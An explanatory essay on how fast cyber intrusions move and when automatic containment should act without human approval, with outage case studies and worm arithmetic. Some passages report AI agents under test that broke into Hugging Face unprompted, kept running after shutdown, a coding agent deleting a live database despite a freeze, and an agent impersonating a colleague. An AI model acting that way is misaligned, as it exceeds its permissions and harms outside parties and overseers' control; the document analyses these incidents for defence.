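Unlike a short circuit or a faulty trading program, an intruder in a computer network chooses when to act and tries not to set off alarms. Requiring a trader to approve each order holds back the program that might be at fault, whereas requiring an analyst to approve each containment delays only the defence. That delay may prevent an employee from losing access by mistake, but it also gives the intruder more time. Defenders mainly need a person to judge independently whether an alarm is real.

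### From entry to damage

Most intrusions begin with one computer or one stolen login. Attackers exploited software flaws in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident investigation firm, examined in 2025, and tricked staff over the phone in another 11% (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Once inside, they look for passwords that open other machines and move through the network until they reach something valuable. Some copy data and leave. Ransomware gangs encrypt the victim's files and demand payment, and many now destroy the backups too.

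The table gives times for 2025. The breakout and theft figures come from CrowdStrike (2026), a security software company, and the rest come from Mandiant.

| Step | Typical time | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers start exploiting a software flaw | 7 days before the repair is available (mean) | |
| One criminal group hands its access to another | 22 seconds after entry (median) | |
| Breakout, when the intruder reaches another computer | 29 minutes after entry (average) | 27 seconds |
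| Theft of data begins | | Within 4 minutes of entry |
| Somebody detects the intruder | 14 days after entry (median) | 393 days (average for one stealthy type of malware) |

Defenders may have much longer than 22 seconds before any harm is done, because that figure measures only how quickly one group of attackers hands access to another. The hand-off took more than eight hours in 2022. It is faster now because the group that breaks in often installs its partner's software at the same moment, but the partner can start work whenever it likes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that only 9% of Mandiant's investigations involved a hand-off. Mandiant sensibly advises treating a minor malware alarm as urgent and cleaning the computer before the partner arrives.

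The 29-minute average breakout time applies to criminal groups. CrowdStrike calls it a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. An intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reached another computer, so the average leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first computer.

Dwell time is the time an intruder spends in a network before detection. It rose from 11 days to 14, and Mandiant attributes the rise to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases and heard about it from an outsider in 34%. The attackers told them in the other 14%, and in 44% of ransomware cases. For many victims, detection takes up nearly all of the intervention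 time, so responding to alarms more quickly would save very little time.

All these figures come from companies that sell protection against the intruders they describe, and neither company sees a representative sample. Mandiant's data, for example, come from organisations that called in investigators. CrowdStrike's press release says that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, but its blog post of the same day reports a 42% *increase* in the number of vulnerabilities exploited that early.

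Figures from later in 2026 will be hard to compare with these. CrowdStrike's August report includes automated attacks, which earlier editions left out, as well as those with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). In the same report, CrowdStrike (2026) found that groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a case in which attackers went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Like the 27-second breakout, this is a single case and is weak evidence of how fast a normal intrusion moves.

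### Worms that outrun everyone

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer with nobody directing it. SQL Slammer, released in 2003, is the standard example of one too fast for people to stop. The number of infected systems doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every vulnerable one, writes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins on his website, MalwareTech (2026), in *Machine Speed is a lie*. In one minute, that rate multiplies the number of infections by

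2^(60 / 8.5) ≈ 133

In the two minutes an analyst might take to understand what was happening, the number of infected computers would grow almost 18,000-fold, if enough vulnerable machines existed.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore and colleagues simulated worm outbreaks to find out what a defence would have to do to contain them. They varied how soon the defence reacted, how it blocked the worm and how much of the internet took part. A filter that recognises the worm's code stops every copy, but a list of infected addresses needs a new entry for each victim and soon falls behind. They concluded that the internet of the time was a long way from having an effective defence.

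A simplified calculation shows why speed and coverage both matter. Suppose a worm as fast as Slammer starts on one of 100,000 vulnerable computers, and a defence then begins to block a fixed share of its attempts to spread. The table shows how many computers the worm has infected ten minutes after its release.

| Defence starts after | Blocks 50% of attempts | Blocks 90% | Blocks 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
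| 30 seconds | 100,000 | 1,200 | 18 |
| 60 seconds | 100,000 | 9,800 | 210 |
| 120 seconds | 100,000 | 90,000 | 21,000 |

Blocking half of the attempts does not stop the spread, however early it starts, because it only lengthens the doubling time from 8.5 seconds to 17. Blocking nearly all of them achieves little if it starts after two minutes. The calculation assumes that every computer can reach every other equally easily and ignores congestion, which slows real worms.

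Even 99% coverage only delays the worm unless somebody also cleans the infected computers. At Slammer's speed, each one infects another about every 12.3 seconds (8.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If a technician cleans it after T seconds, and the defence blocks a share c of its attempts, it passes the worm to

(1 − c) · T / 12.3

other computers. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1. With cleaning after an hour, T is 3,600 and the defence has to block about 99.7% of attempts.

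People can sometimes limit the damage without matching a worm's speed. In 2017, Hutchins used a kill switch in the WannaCry worm's code to stop it from encrypting more victims' files. He estimates that the worm reached 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. It is still spreading today, but without encrypting files.

### How automatic containment works

Automatic containment starts with a detection score. Software monitors each computer and account, and adds points for behaviour that is common in attacks and rare otherwise. When the total passes a threshold, the software contains the computer or account, and a person checks afterwards. The following invented example uses a threshold of 80 points.

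| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A laptop in the accounts department tries to log in to 40 servers within a minute, which scores 50 points |
| 10:01 | It runs a program that reads stored passwords, which scores another 40 |
| 10:01 | The software isolates the laptop, so that it can communicate only with the security team, and suspends its user's account |
| 10:15 | An analyst opens the case and rings the user |
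| 10:25 | The analyst learns that a technician was testing a new backup tool, and releases the laptop and the account |

The user lost 24 minutes of work. If the alarm had been real, automatic isolation would have given the intruder one minute, compared with 25 if an analyst had to approve it first. The average breakout takes 29 minutes, so the analyst would have stopped an average criminal with a few minutes to spare, but not one who was stealing data within four minutes.

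An intruder with a valid password can continue from another computer after the first is isolated, so suspending the account matters as much as isolating the machine. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders logged in with real credentials.

Milder responses are also possible. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* suggests a temporary block, or a limit on the number of requests, for any user or system that produces an abnormal number of errors. Hundreds of failed logins across four systems in ten minutes would qualify, since legitimate work rarely causes that. A temporary block expires, so a mistaken one does limited harm even if no analyst reviews it.

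The analyst in the example is on the loop, and whoever chose the points and the threshold answers for the isolation.

### False alarms and missed intrusions

A lower threshold catches more intruders and also cuts off more innocent users. How many more depends on the base rate, the share of computers that an intruder really controls. This share is usually tiny. If it is p, and the software isolates a share D of compromised computers and a share F of healthy ones, the chance that an isolated computer is compromised is

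p · D / (p · D + (1 − p) · F)

Suppose a company has 100,000 computers and an intruder controls 10 of them. The detection rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Compromised computers isolated | Healthy computers isolated | Chance that an isolated computer is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (D = 99%, F = 1%) | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Medium (D = 90%, F = 0.1%) | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| High (D = 60%, F = 0.01%) | 6 | 10 | 38% |

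At the medium threshold, 11 of every 12 isolations are mistakes. The software wrongly isolates only one healthy computer in a thousand, but healthy computers far outnumber compromised ones.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 3 more compromised computers and cuts off 90 more healthy ones, which is worthwhile if missing a compromised computer does more than 30 times as much harm as isolating a healthy one. Moving from medium to low catches only 0.9 more compromised computers and cuts off 900 more healthy ones, so a miss would have to do more than 1,000 times as much harm. A company might accept the medium threshold for laptops but require the high one, or an analyst's approval, for the servers that run its business.

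Missing some compromised computers can undo the benefit of containing the others. At the high threshold, the intruder keeps four machines and now knows that the defenders have detected the intrusion.

At ten minutes each, the alarms take 168 hours to review at the low threshold, 18 hours at the medium one and less than three at the high one. Analysts with 168 hours of mostly false alarms to review will probably ignore them, as clinicians did when they got too many reminders.

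Software can improve the trade-off by combining signals. If two warning signs each appear independently on 1% of healthy computers, both appear on only 0.01%. But the signs are often not independent, since a single faulty update can produce both on thousands of computers at once.

### How long the Hugging Face attack took to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

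| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | | A team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | An alarm leads staff to suspicious activity in a test, and they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | After another alarm, staff take the affected software offline, make repairs and resume testing |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | Earliest attacker action that investigators later recovered | |
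| 11–13 July | The agents are inside its main systems | |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action | |
| 16 July | It discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 July | | It asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | | An alarm reports unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | | It identifies its agents as the likely attackers, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

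Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which would put detection at around Saturday 11 July. Kaspersky says Hugging Face's software detected the attack but didn't get the staff's attention, and that its defences had blocked related attempts for several days without anyone following up. The agents had administrator rights within 13 hours. That is fast, but a responder who looked into the early alarms within an hour or two would have had time to act.

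Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't give the time of the first alarm, but it reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. Language models helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, so analysis was not the bottleneck. Recovery took more work. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

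OpenAI's intervention time was much longer. It identified its agents a week after the attack had ended and 11 days after the earliest recovered action. OpenAI's first public account (2026) says that its security team discovered the activity internally, which is true of the alarm on 19 July but leaves out how late that was. The monitoring had worked on 27 June, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that it was inadequate. Someone had an alarm that day and the chance to stop the test, but judged that this wasn't necessary, and a faster alarm wouldn't have changed that decision.

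The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found stolen credentials in files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Until then, Hugging Face could remove the intruder from its own systems but could not hold anyone responsible or stop the attack at its source. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into more of the company's own systems. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but it then found one more copy running on 29 July.

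### The dispute over "machine speed"

Joe Slowik, who directs cybersecurity alerting strategy at Dataminr, told a conference in June 2026 that defences which rely only on people are "doomed to fail". According to Infosecurity Magazine, he argued that an analyst can no longer investigate and report on an intrusion before the attacker has moved on. He gave the example of React2Shell, a software flaw that attackers exploited within hours of its discovery. He said a team working without AI might have needed days just to report on how to respond.

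In his MalwareTech essay, Hutchins argues that security companies have invented the emergency over AI-powered attacks. He points out that attacks have been automatic since 1988, when the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. Language models are among the slowest kinds of automation, and he estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". He says most criminals would rather rent a proven tool than build something with AI, and notes that PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project. He thinks known preventive measures can stop even the fastest attacks without AI.

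The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Slowik also said that people will still make the decisions, with help from AI. The React2Shell case concerns how quickly defenders repair a flaw, so it supports faster preparation at least as much as faster reaction.

Hutchins is right that fast attacks are not new, and the Hugging Face attack supports his point that language models are slow. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The Slammer worm would have grown sixfold in that time. But a worm repeats the same method on every computer, while intruders who choose each next step have until now usually been people, so a human intruder is the fairer comparison. A person can type a command every 22 seconds but can't keep that up for four days and nights, so the agents remove a delay that used to help defenders.

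There is less evidence that criminals have made the same change. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in 2025 by groups that use AI, but AI may have made no difference in some of them. In its press release, CrowdStrike also credits AI with the fall in breakout time, without showing that AI caused it. Mandiant has similar reasons to play up the threat, but it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. The best-documented attacks run by AI came from AI companies' own tests. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Criminals may well follow, and the lack of cases in 2025 is weak evidence that there will be few in 2027.

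Hutchins has the stronger case on prevention. Most of Kaspersky's recommendations after the Hugging Face attack are ordinary good practice, such as isolating computers that process strangers' files, restricting outgoing connections and not keeping many passwords in one place. OpenAI likewise says in its report that isolation and limited access are as vital as ever. Installing patches promptly is not enough, because Mandiant estimates that the average exploited flaw is first attacked a week before a patch exists. Barriers between parts of a network don't depend on defenders knowing about the flaw.

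Prevention also affects how much time people have to respond. If existing barriers block 99% of the paths a worm like Slammer could use, its doubling time rises from 8.5 seconds to about 14 minutes, which gives an analyst time to call a colleague before deciding what to do.

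## Damage done by automatic cyber defences

If containment software isolates the wrong laptop, one employee loses part of a morning, but a fault in the defence software itself can stop millions of computers, for the same reasons that make the software useful. It has high privileges because it must inspect and stop other programs. Organisations install it on nearly every machine because intruders look for unprotected ones. Vendors send it new instructions within minutes because attackers keep changing their methods.

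Copies of one program also make the same mistake together, whereas human mistakes, as Scharre points out, vary from person to person. An analyst who misjudges an alarm might cut off one office while a colleague elsewhere judges the same alarm correctly.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the part in the kernel loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

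The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But "rapid response content", the lists of suspicious behaviour that the sensor looks for, was not released in stages, and customers could not delay it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that this content is configuration data and not code, though the content could still crash a computer.

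| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | A new sensor version adds a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplies only 20 values to compare with them |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four patterns of this type go out and cause no trouble, because they accept anything in the 21st field |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more go out, and one requires a particular value in the 21st field. Sensors look for a value that isn't there, read memory past the end of the list and crash Windows |
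| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty file |

An automatic checker had approved the file. It compared each pattern with the written definition, which wrongly specified 21 values, so it could not catch that mistake. CrowdStrike also trusted the file because a test in March and the four earlier releases had gone well.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, which protected only computers that hadn't yet received the file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, such as airlines.

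TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines that kept crashing and restarting, many too quickly to download a correction. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published scripts to speed up repairs.

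By 24 July more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online, and by 29 July about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still offline on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

A staged release would have prevented most of the damage. The fault took effect the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity to the sensor, so a short trial would probably have revealed it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Having a person read the file would have helped less, because the pattern looked valid and the mistake was apparent only from the sensor's code. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern, releases it in stages and lets customers choose when to accept it.

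The delay would have cost very little that day, because the purpose of the update was to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Other updates are more urgent. Suppose that p is the chance that an update has a fault that a trial would reveal, D is the damage if that fault reached everyone, and e is the damage attackers do each hour to computers still waiting for the update. A wait of w hours is worthwhile if

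e · w < p · D

Suppose one update in 10,000 has such a fault, and the fault would disable 8.5 million machines for eight hours each. Then p · D is 6,800 machine-hours. If each intrusion does damage equivalent to 80 machine-hours, waiting an hour is worthwhile unless it lets attackers into more than 85 extra machines. A worm that spread as fast as Slammer would infect more than that within a minute.

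### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its defences scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The scoring model relies on a file that lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare's database rebuilt this file every five minutes, and its systems then sent it to every machine in the network.

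On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query that built the file then returned duplicate rows, which raised the number of traits from about 60 to above the limit of 200. The software that read the file failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The times below come from the timeline Cloudflare (2025) published that day.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
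| 11:05 | Engineers change the database |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Staff start to investigate |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the bot file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop its distribution |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Detection took three minutes and diagnosis about two hours. Staff suspected a large attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, failed at the same time by coincidence. The network also kept recovering and failing again, because engineers were changing the database gradually and some five-minute runs produced a good file while others produced a bad one. Making the change gradually made the cause harder to find, and it didn't limit the damage because each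 bad file still went to the whole network.

Scharre describes a similar difficulty at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An automatic valve correctly opened to relieve pressure, but then stuck open and let out cooling water. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover this. In both cases, people were looking for a threat while a protective device was causing the harm.

On Cloudflare's older software, the file didn't cause errors, but every request received a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare bot check that had also failed.

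Nobody could properly review 288 new files a day, one every five minutes. An automatic size check that kept the last good file in use would have prevented the outage and added almost no delay. Trying each file on a few machines for five minutes would also have limited the outage, but would have delayed the recognition of new bots by five minutes. Five minutes of slightly outdated scores would have done far less harm than three hours of errors, even though Cloudflare considers quick distribution critical because attackers change tactics quickly.

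The outage of 5 December began with urgent work on React2Shell, the flaw that attackers had exploited within hours. It let them run their own code on a server without logging in, and TechInformed reports that it had the maximum severity score of 10. Cloudflare was gradually raising the amount of each request that its filter could examine from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

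Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure when they used a kill switch on a rule, but nobody had ever applied the switch to that kind of rule. Doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors from 08:47 until engineers reversed the change at 09:12.

Cloudflare released the larger inspection limit, which was the protective change, in stages, but did not stage the apparently harmless shutdown of the testing tool. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so turning it off gradually would not in itself have exposed anyone. A gradual shutdown might have delayed the larger limit, but Cloudflare had already issued rules to block attacks on the flaw, so customers would have had some protection in the meantime.

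Cloudflare had started building staged releases for this kind of change after the November outage but hadn't finished. It now froze other changes to its network and gave the work top priority under the name ["Code Orange: Fail Small"]. It also planned to make more of its software "fail open", so that a faulty file would make it use an older one or let traffic through without a score. Failing open keeps a website running but may admit attackers, while failing closed keeps everyone out. A news site and a bank could reasonably choose differently, and Cloudflare says some services will probably offer the choice.

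### Provoking a lockout

An attacker can lock out innocent people by making them look malicious. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so someone who knows only the username can lock out its owner by repeatedly entering wrong ones. The same weakness exists wherever software blocks an account or network address because of behaviour that an outsider can imitate. If an office shares one address, blocking it cuts off everyone there.

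The usual false-alarm rate is a poor guide to the risk that an attacker will deliberately trigger an automatic defence, because it measures accidental mistakes. An attacker can choose the victims and the moment, and might lock out the administrators just before the real intrusion. Spoofing in financial markets relies on similar deception.

Defenders can make such lockouts less useful to attackers by making the locks temporary and keeping a separate emergency account for administrators. Software can also require evidence that an outsider can't easily fake before it isolates a computer. A limit on automatic isolations per hour would bring in an analyst when there are unusually many, but it would also slow the response to a real worm. The analyst can use independent judgement, for example by asking why 300 employees mistyped their passwords in the same minute.

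### Automatic retaliation

Software could also respond to an attack by attacking its apparent source, which is known as hacking back. In August 2014 *Wired* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was developing a program called MonsterMind to do this. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the main passage, which says the program would look for traffic typical of foreign cyberattacks, block it and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". Automatic blocking had existed for decades, so the new capability was the retaliation.

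The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* attributes the account to interviews with Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's secrets. The NSA declined to comment on the details. Wired described the program as "in the works", which doesn't establish that it ever operated.

Snowden's main objection was that automatic counterattacks could hit the wrong target. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia. The United States might then strike back at a Russian hospital. If software identified the source correctly 99% of the time, 1,000 counterattacks would hit about ten innocent targets, and an attacker who wanted to provoke a conflict could raise that number. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it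 until a week after the attack ended.

If an automatic defence program attacks a hospital, defenders can't undo the damage the way they can lift a mistaken block. No person would have decided to attack the hospital, so the only people to answer for the damage would be those who built the program or switched it on.

Two such programs might also set each other off. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) imagines that country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's software attacks A's network in return, A's software responds, and the growing volume of attacks triggers preset rules that add new targets. The essay compares this to a price war on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program set its price at 1.27059 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program charged 0.9983 times the first seller's price. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices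 by

1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

From a starting price of $100, about 52 rounds would be enough to reach the $23.6 million that the book eventually cost.

The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. If country A answers each attack with one a times as strong, and country B answers with one b times as strong, the conflict grows when a · b is greater than 1 and fades when it is less than 1. If both always responded at 90% strength, each country's attack would be 81% as strong as its previous one. But countries have no agreed way to measure the strength of a cyberattack, so each might think its own response was milder than the attack it answered.

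### How far the comparison with markets holds

Scharre uses the 2010 Flash Crash to argue that automatic military systems could escalate a conflict in what he calls a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asks whether such systems could interact too fast for people to control.

In both markets and cyber conflict, rivals keep their programs secret, so nobody can test how the programs will interact, and a fast response from one can provoke a response from another. Whoever shows caution first can also be at a disadvantage. Defense One describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would gain by stopping, but the one that stops first leaves itself exposed to the other.

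A flash war would be harder to stop than a market crash because battlefields have no trading halts, according to an essay excerpted by the think tank CNAS (2018). Nobody can cancel a cyberattack afterwards either, the way exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010.

But a flash war would also be harder to start. A trading program can buy from any seller within microseconds, while an attacker needs a weakness in the particular network it wants to enter. Defense One concedes that hacking back is "extremely challenging", so two automatic systems might run out of reachable targets before the conflict grew very large. AI agents that find weaknesses on their own weaken this argument, although the ones that attacked Hugging Face still took hours to gain administrator rights.

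Governments would also have to let software strike back without human approval. Defense One wrote in 2015 that hacking back was neither current nor expected US policy. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues more generally that common fears about military AI overlook that armed forces use these systems as one part of a larger process for deciding on the use of force. That is a fair objection to many scenarios, but it wouldn't apply to a program like MonsterMind, whose purpose was to remove people from the decision.

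The prediction of a flash war therefore relies on analogy. Defense One cites three historical examples, the Amazon price war, the Soviet false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983 and the Flash Crash, but none was an exchange of cyberattacks. The argument against automatic retaliation is stronger, because it holds even if retaliation wouldn't lead to escalation. Software can block an attack immediately and let people decide whether to counterattack, and they can take days to establish who was responsible.

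## Moving the human decision ahead of the event

If a company lets software block attacks but not strike back, somebody has made the important decision before any attack begins. The same method works for other fast systems. An accountable person sets a machine's pre-authorised limits, meaning the actions it may take without approval and the bounds on those actions. Any other action waits for a person's approval or, if it can't wait, doesn't happen.

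Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a version of this approach for software security and calls the limits set in advance an "action envelope". An action belongs in the envelope only if the organisation can undo it within a time it can tolerate. Ghanem also considers how much harm a wrong action would do, whether a competent person would have time to review it, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker can influence the machine's inputs. Reversibility matters most, because a mistake that people can undo does limited harm.

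Under this scheme, software may sort alerts with nobody watching, and may block a network address if the block expires by itself. It may isolate a working server only if the company has tested an automatic way to restore it. Otherwise a person has to approve the action. Ghanem argues for the scheme but reports no experiment on whether it works.

### What counts as reversible

An action can be reversible once but not a thousand times. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to check an isolated laptop and release it. If w analysts are available, each laptop takes r minutes and the company can tolerate an isolation of T minutes, the largest number of laptops it can safely isolate at once is

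N = w · T / r

With five analysts, 15 minutes per laptop and a tolerable time of four hours, the size limit N is 5 × 240 / 15 = 80 laptops. If the software isolates 800 laptops, the last employee waits 40 hours. The limit therefore lets analysts reverse every isolation within the tolerable time.

Restoring a machine to an earlier state may also leave its effects on the outside world in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that couldn't find a colleague called Alex Turner, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Resetting the agent would not have changed the name back. A language model classified the failures,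 so the counts are rough, but the difference between resetting an agent and undoing its effects doesn't depend on them.

Reversibility can also protect against an agent that ignores instructions. Ghanem recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The users restored the data from a backup. The supplier then separated test data from live data and improved its tools for undoing changes. These measures are more dependable than a firmer instruction.

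### The parts of a set of limits

The table shows what a company might decide about software that isolates laptops, and which of the operator's three contributions each part restores.

| Part | Invented rule | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | The software may isolate laptops, but an analyst must approve the isolation of a server | Judgement, exercised in advance, and answerability |
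| Size and rate limits | At most 80 laptops at once, and 20 new ones an hour | Delay, once the software reaches a limit |
| Automatic expiry | A block on a network address ends after an hour | None of the three, but it limits the harm if nobody reviews the block |
| Staged release | A new detection rule runs on 1% of laptops for an hour before the rest receive it | Delay |
| Independent monitor | A separate program counts isolations and stops the software if it exceeds a limit | A little judgement |
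| Safe default | If the software loses contact with the monitor, it keeps existing isolations but starts no new ones | Delay |
| Later review | An analyst checks a random sample of isolations every week | Judgement, in time for the next case, and answerability |
| Authority to widen | Only a named manager can raise a limit, in writing and with reasons | Answerability and some delay |

Some actions should not expire automatically. HSE advises that the automatic trips that shut down a dangerous process should not reset themselves without good justification, because the plant might restart with the fault still present. A block on a network address can safely expire if the software will block the address again when the attack resumes. Reconnecting an isolated laptop is more like restarting the plant, because it could let an intruder carry on. When the time limit on the isolation is reached, the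 software should call an analyst and leave the laptop isolated.

How much a staged release catches depends on how common the fault is. If a new rule breaks a share q of laptops and the company tries it on n of them, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In a trial on 1,000 laptops, a fault that affects one laptop in 500 shows up 86% of the time, and one that affects one in 10,000 shows up about 10% of the time. The rarer fault would break about ten laptops in a company of 100,000, so missing it matters less. The formula doesn't cover faults that appear only under particular conditions, such as the one in CrowdStrike's sensor.

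An independent monitor has to be able to act on a problem as well as detect it. In Wang and colleagues' sample, something flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. The monitor should also work differently from the software it watches. Ghanem cites a preliminary study in which five AI-written versions of a program decided by majority vote. The vote gained less than half the reliability that independent versions would have provided, because different models tended to fail on the same tests. A simple counter that stops the software at 80 isolations can't assess intrusions, but it doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

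Under the safe default in the table, an intruder who cuts the link to the monitor also stops all new isolations. The company could instead let the software continue under a tighter limit, perhaps ten laptops, until someone restores the link. That would give less protection against faulty software but more against an intruder.

### When it is worth acting without approval

Suppose the software makes 1,000 isolations a year. If 5% are wrong and each of these lasts 30 minutes, employees lose 50 × 0.5 = 25 machine-hours a year. The alternative is a queue in which an analyst approves each isolation after 20 minutes. If an intrusion doubles every five minutes, it grows from one computer to

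2^(20/5) = 16

before the analyst approves the isolation.

Most intrusions would spread much less in 20 minutes. Suppose only one a year would spread this fast, and each of the 15 extra computers takes eight hours to clean. Waiting then loses 120 machine-hours a year, nearly five times as many as the mistaken isolations would, even if the analyst catches every mistake. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

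| Assumption | Cost of acting automatically (machine-hours a year) | Cost of waiting (machine-hours a year) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25 | 120 | Act |
| The analyst approves after 5 minutes | 25 | 8 | Wait |
| The intrusion doubles every 20 minutes | 25 | 8 | Wait |
| A fast intrusion happens once in ten years | 25 | 12 | Wait |
| Each mistaken isolation lasts three hours | 150 | 120 | Wait |
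| One of the 50 mistakes cuts off a server that 200 people need | 125 | 120 | Wait, narrowly |
| 92% of isolations are wrong | 460 | 120 | Wait |

With the other assumptions unchanged, waiting becomes the better choice if the queue is shorter than about ten minutes, the intrusion takes longer than about ten minutes to double, or more than 24% of isolations are wrong.

The 5% error rate is optimistic, since 92% of isolations at the medium threshold in the earlier example were mistakes. A company should measure its own error rate before relying on this argument. But counting only machine-hours leaves out stolen data and ransom payments, which could make one fast intrusion far more expensive than 120 hours of cleaning.

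The server row shows why the company needn't apply the same rule to every machine. It can let the software isolate laptops at once but require an analyst's approval for the few servers that many people depend on.

### How engineers credit each layer of protection

A company that has several safeguards needs to know how much protection they give together. Chemical engineers estimate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a common way to apply IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

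accidents per year = f · p₁ · p₂ · p₃

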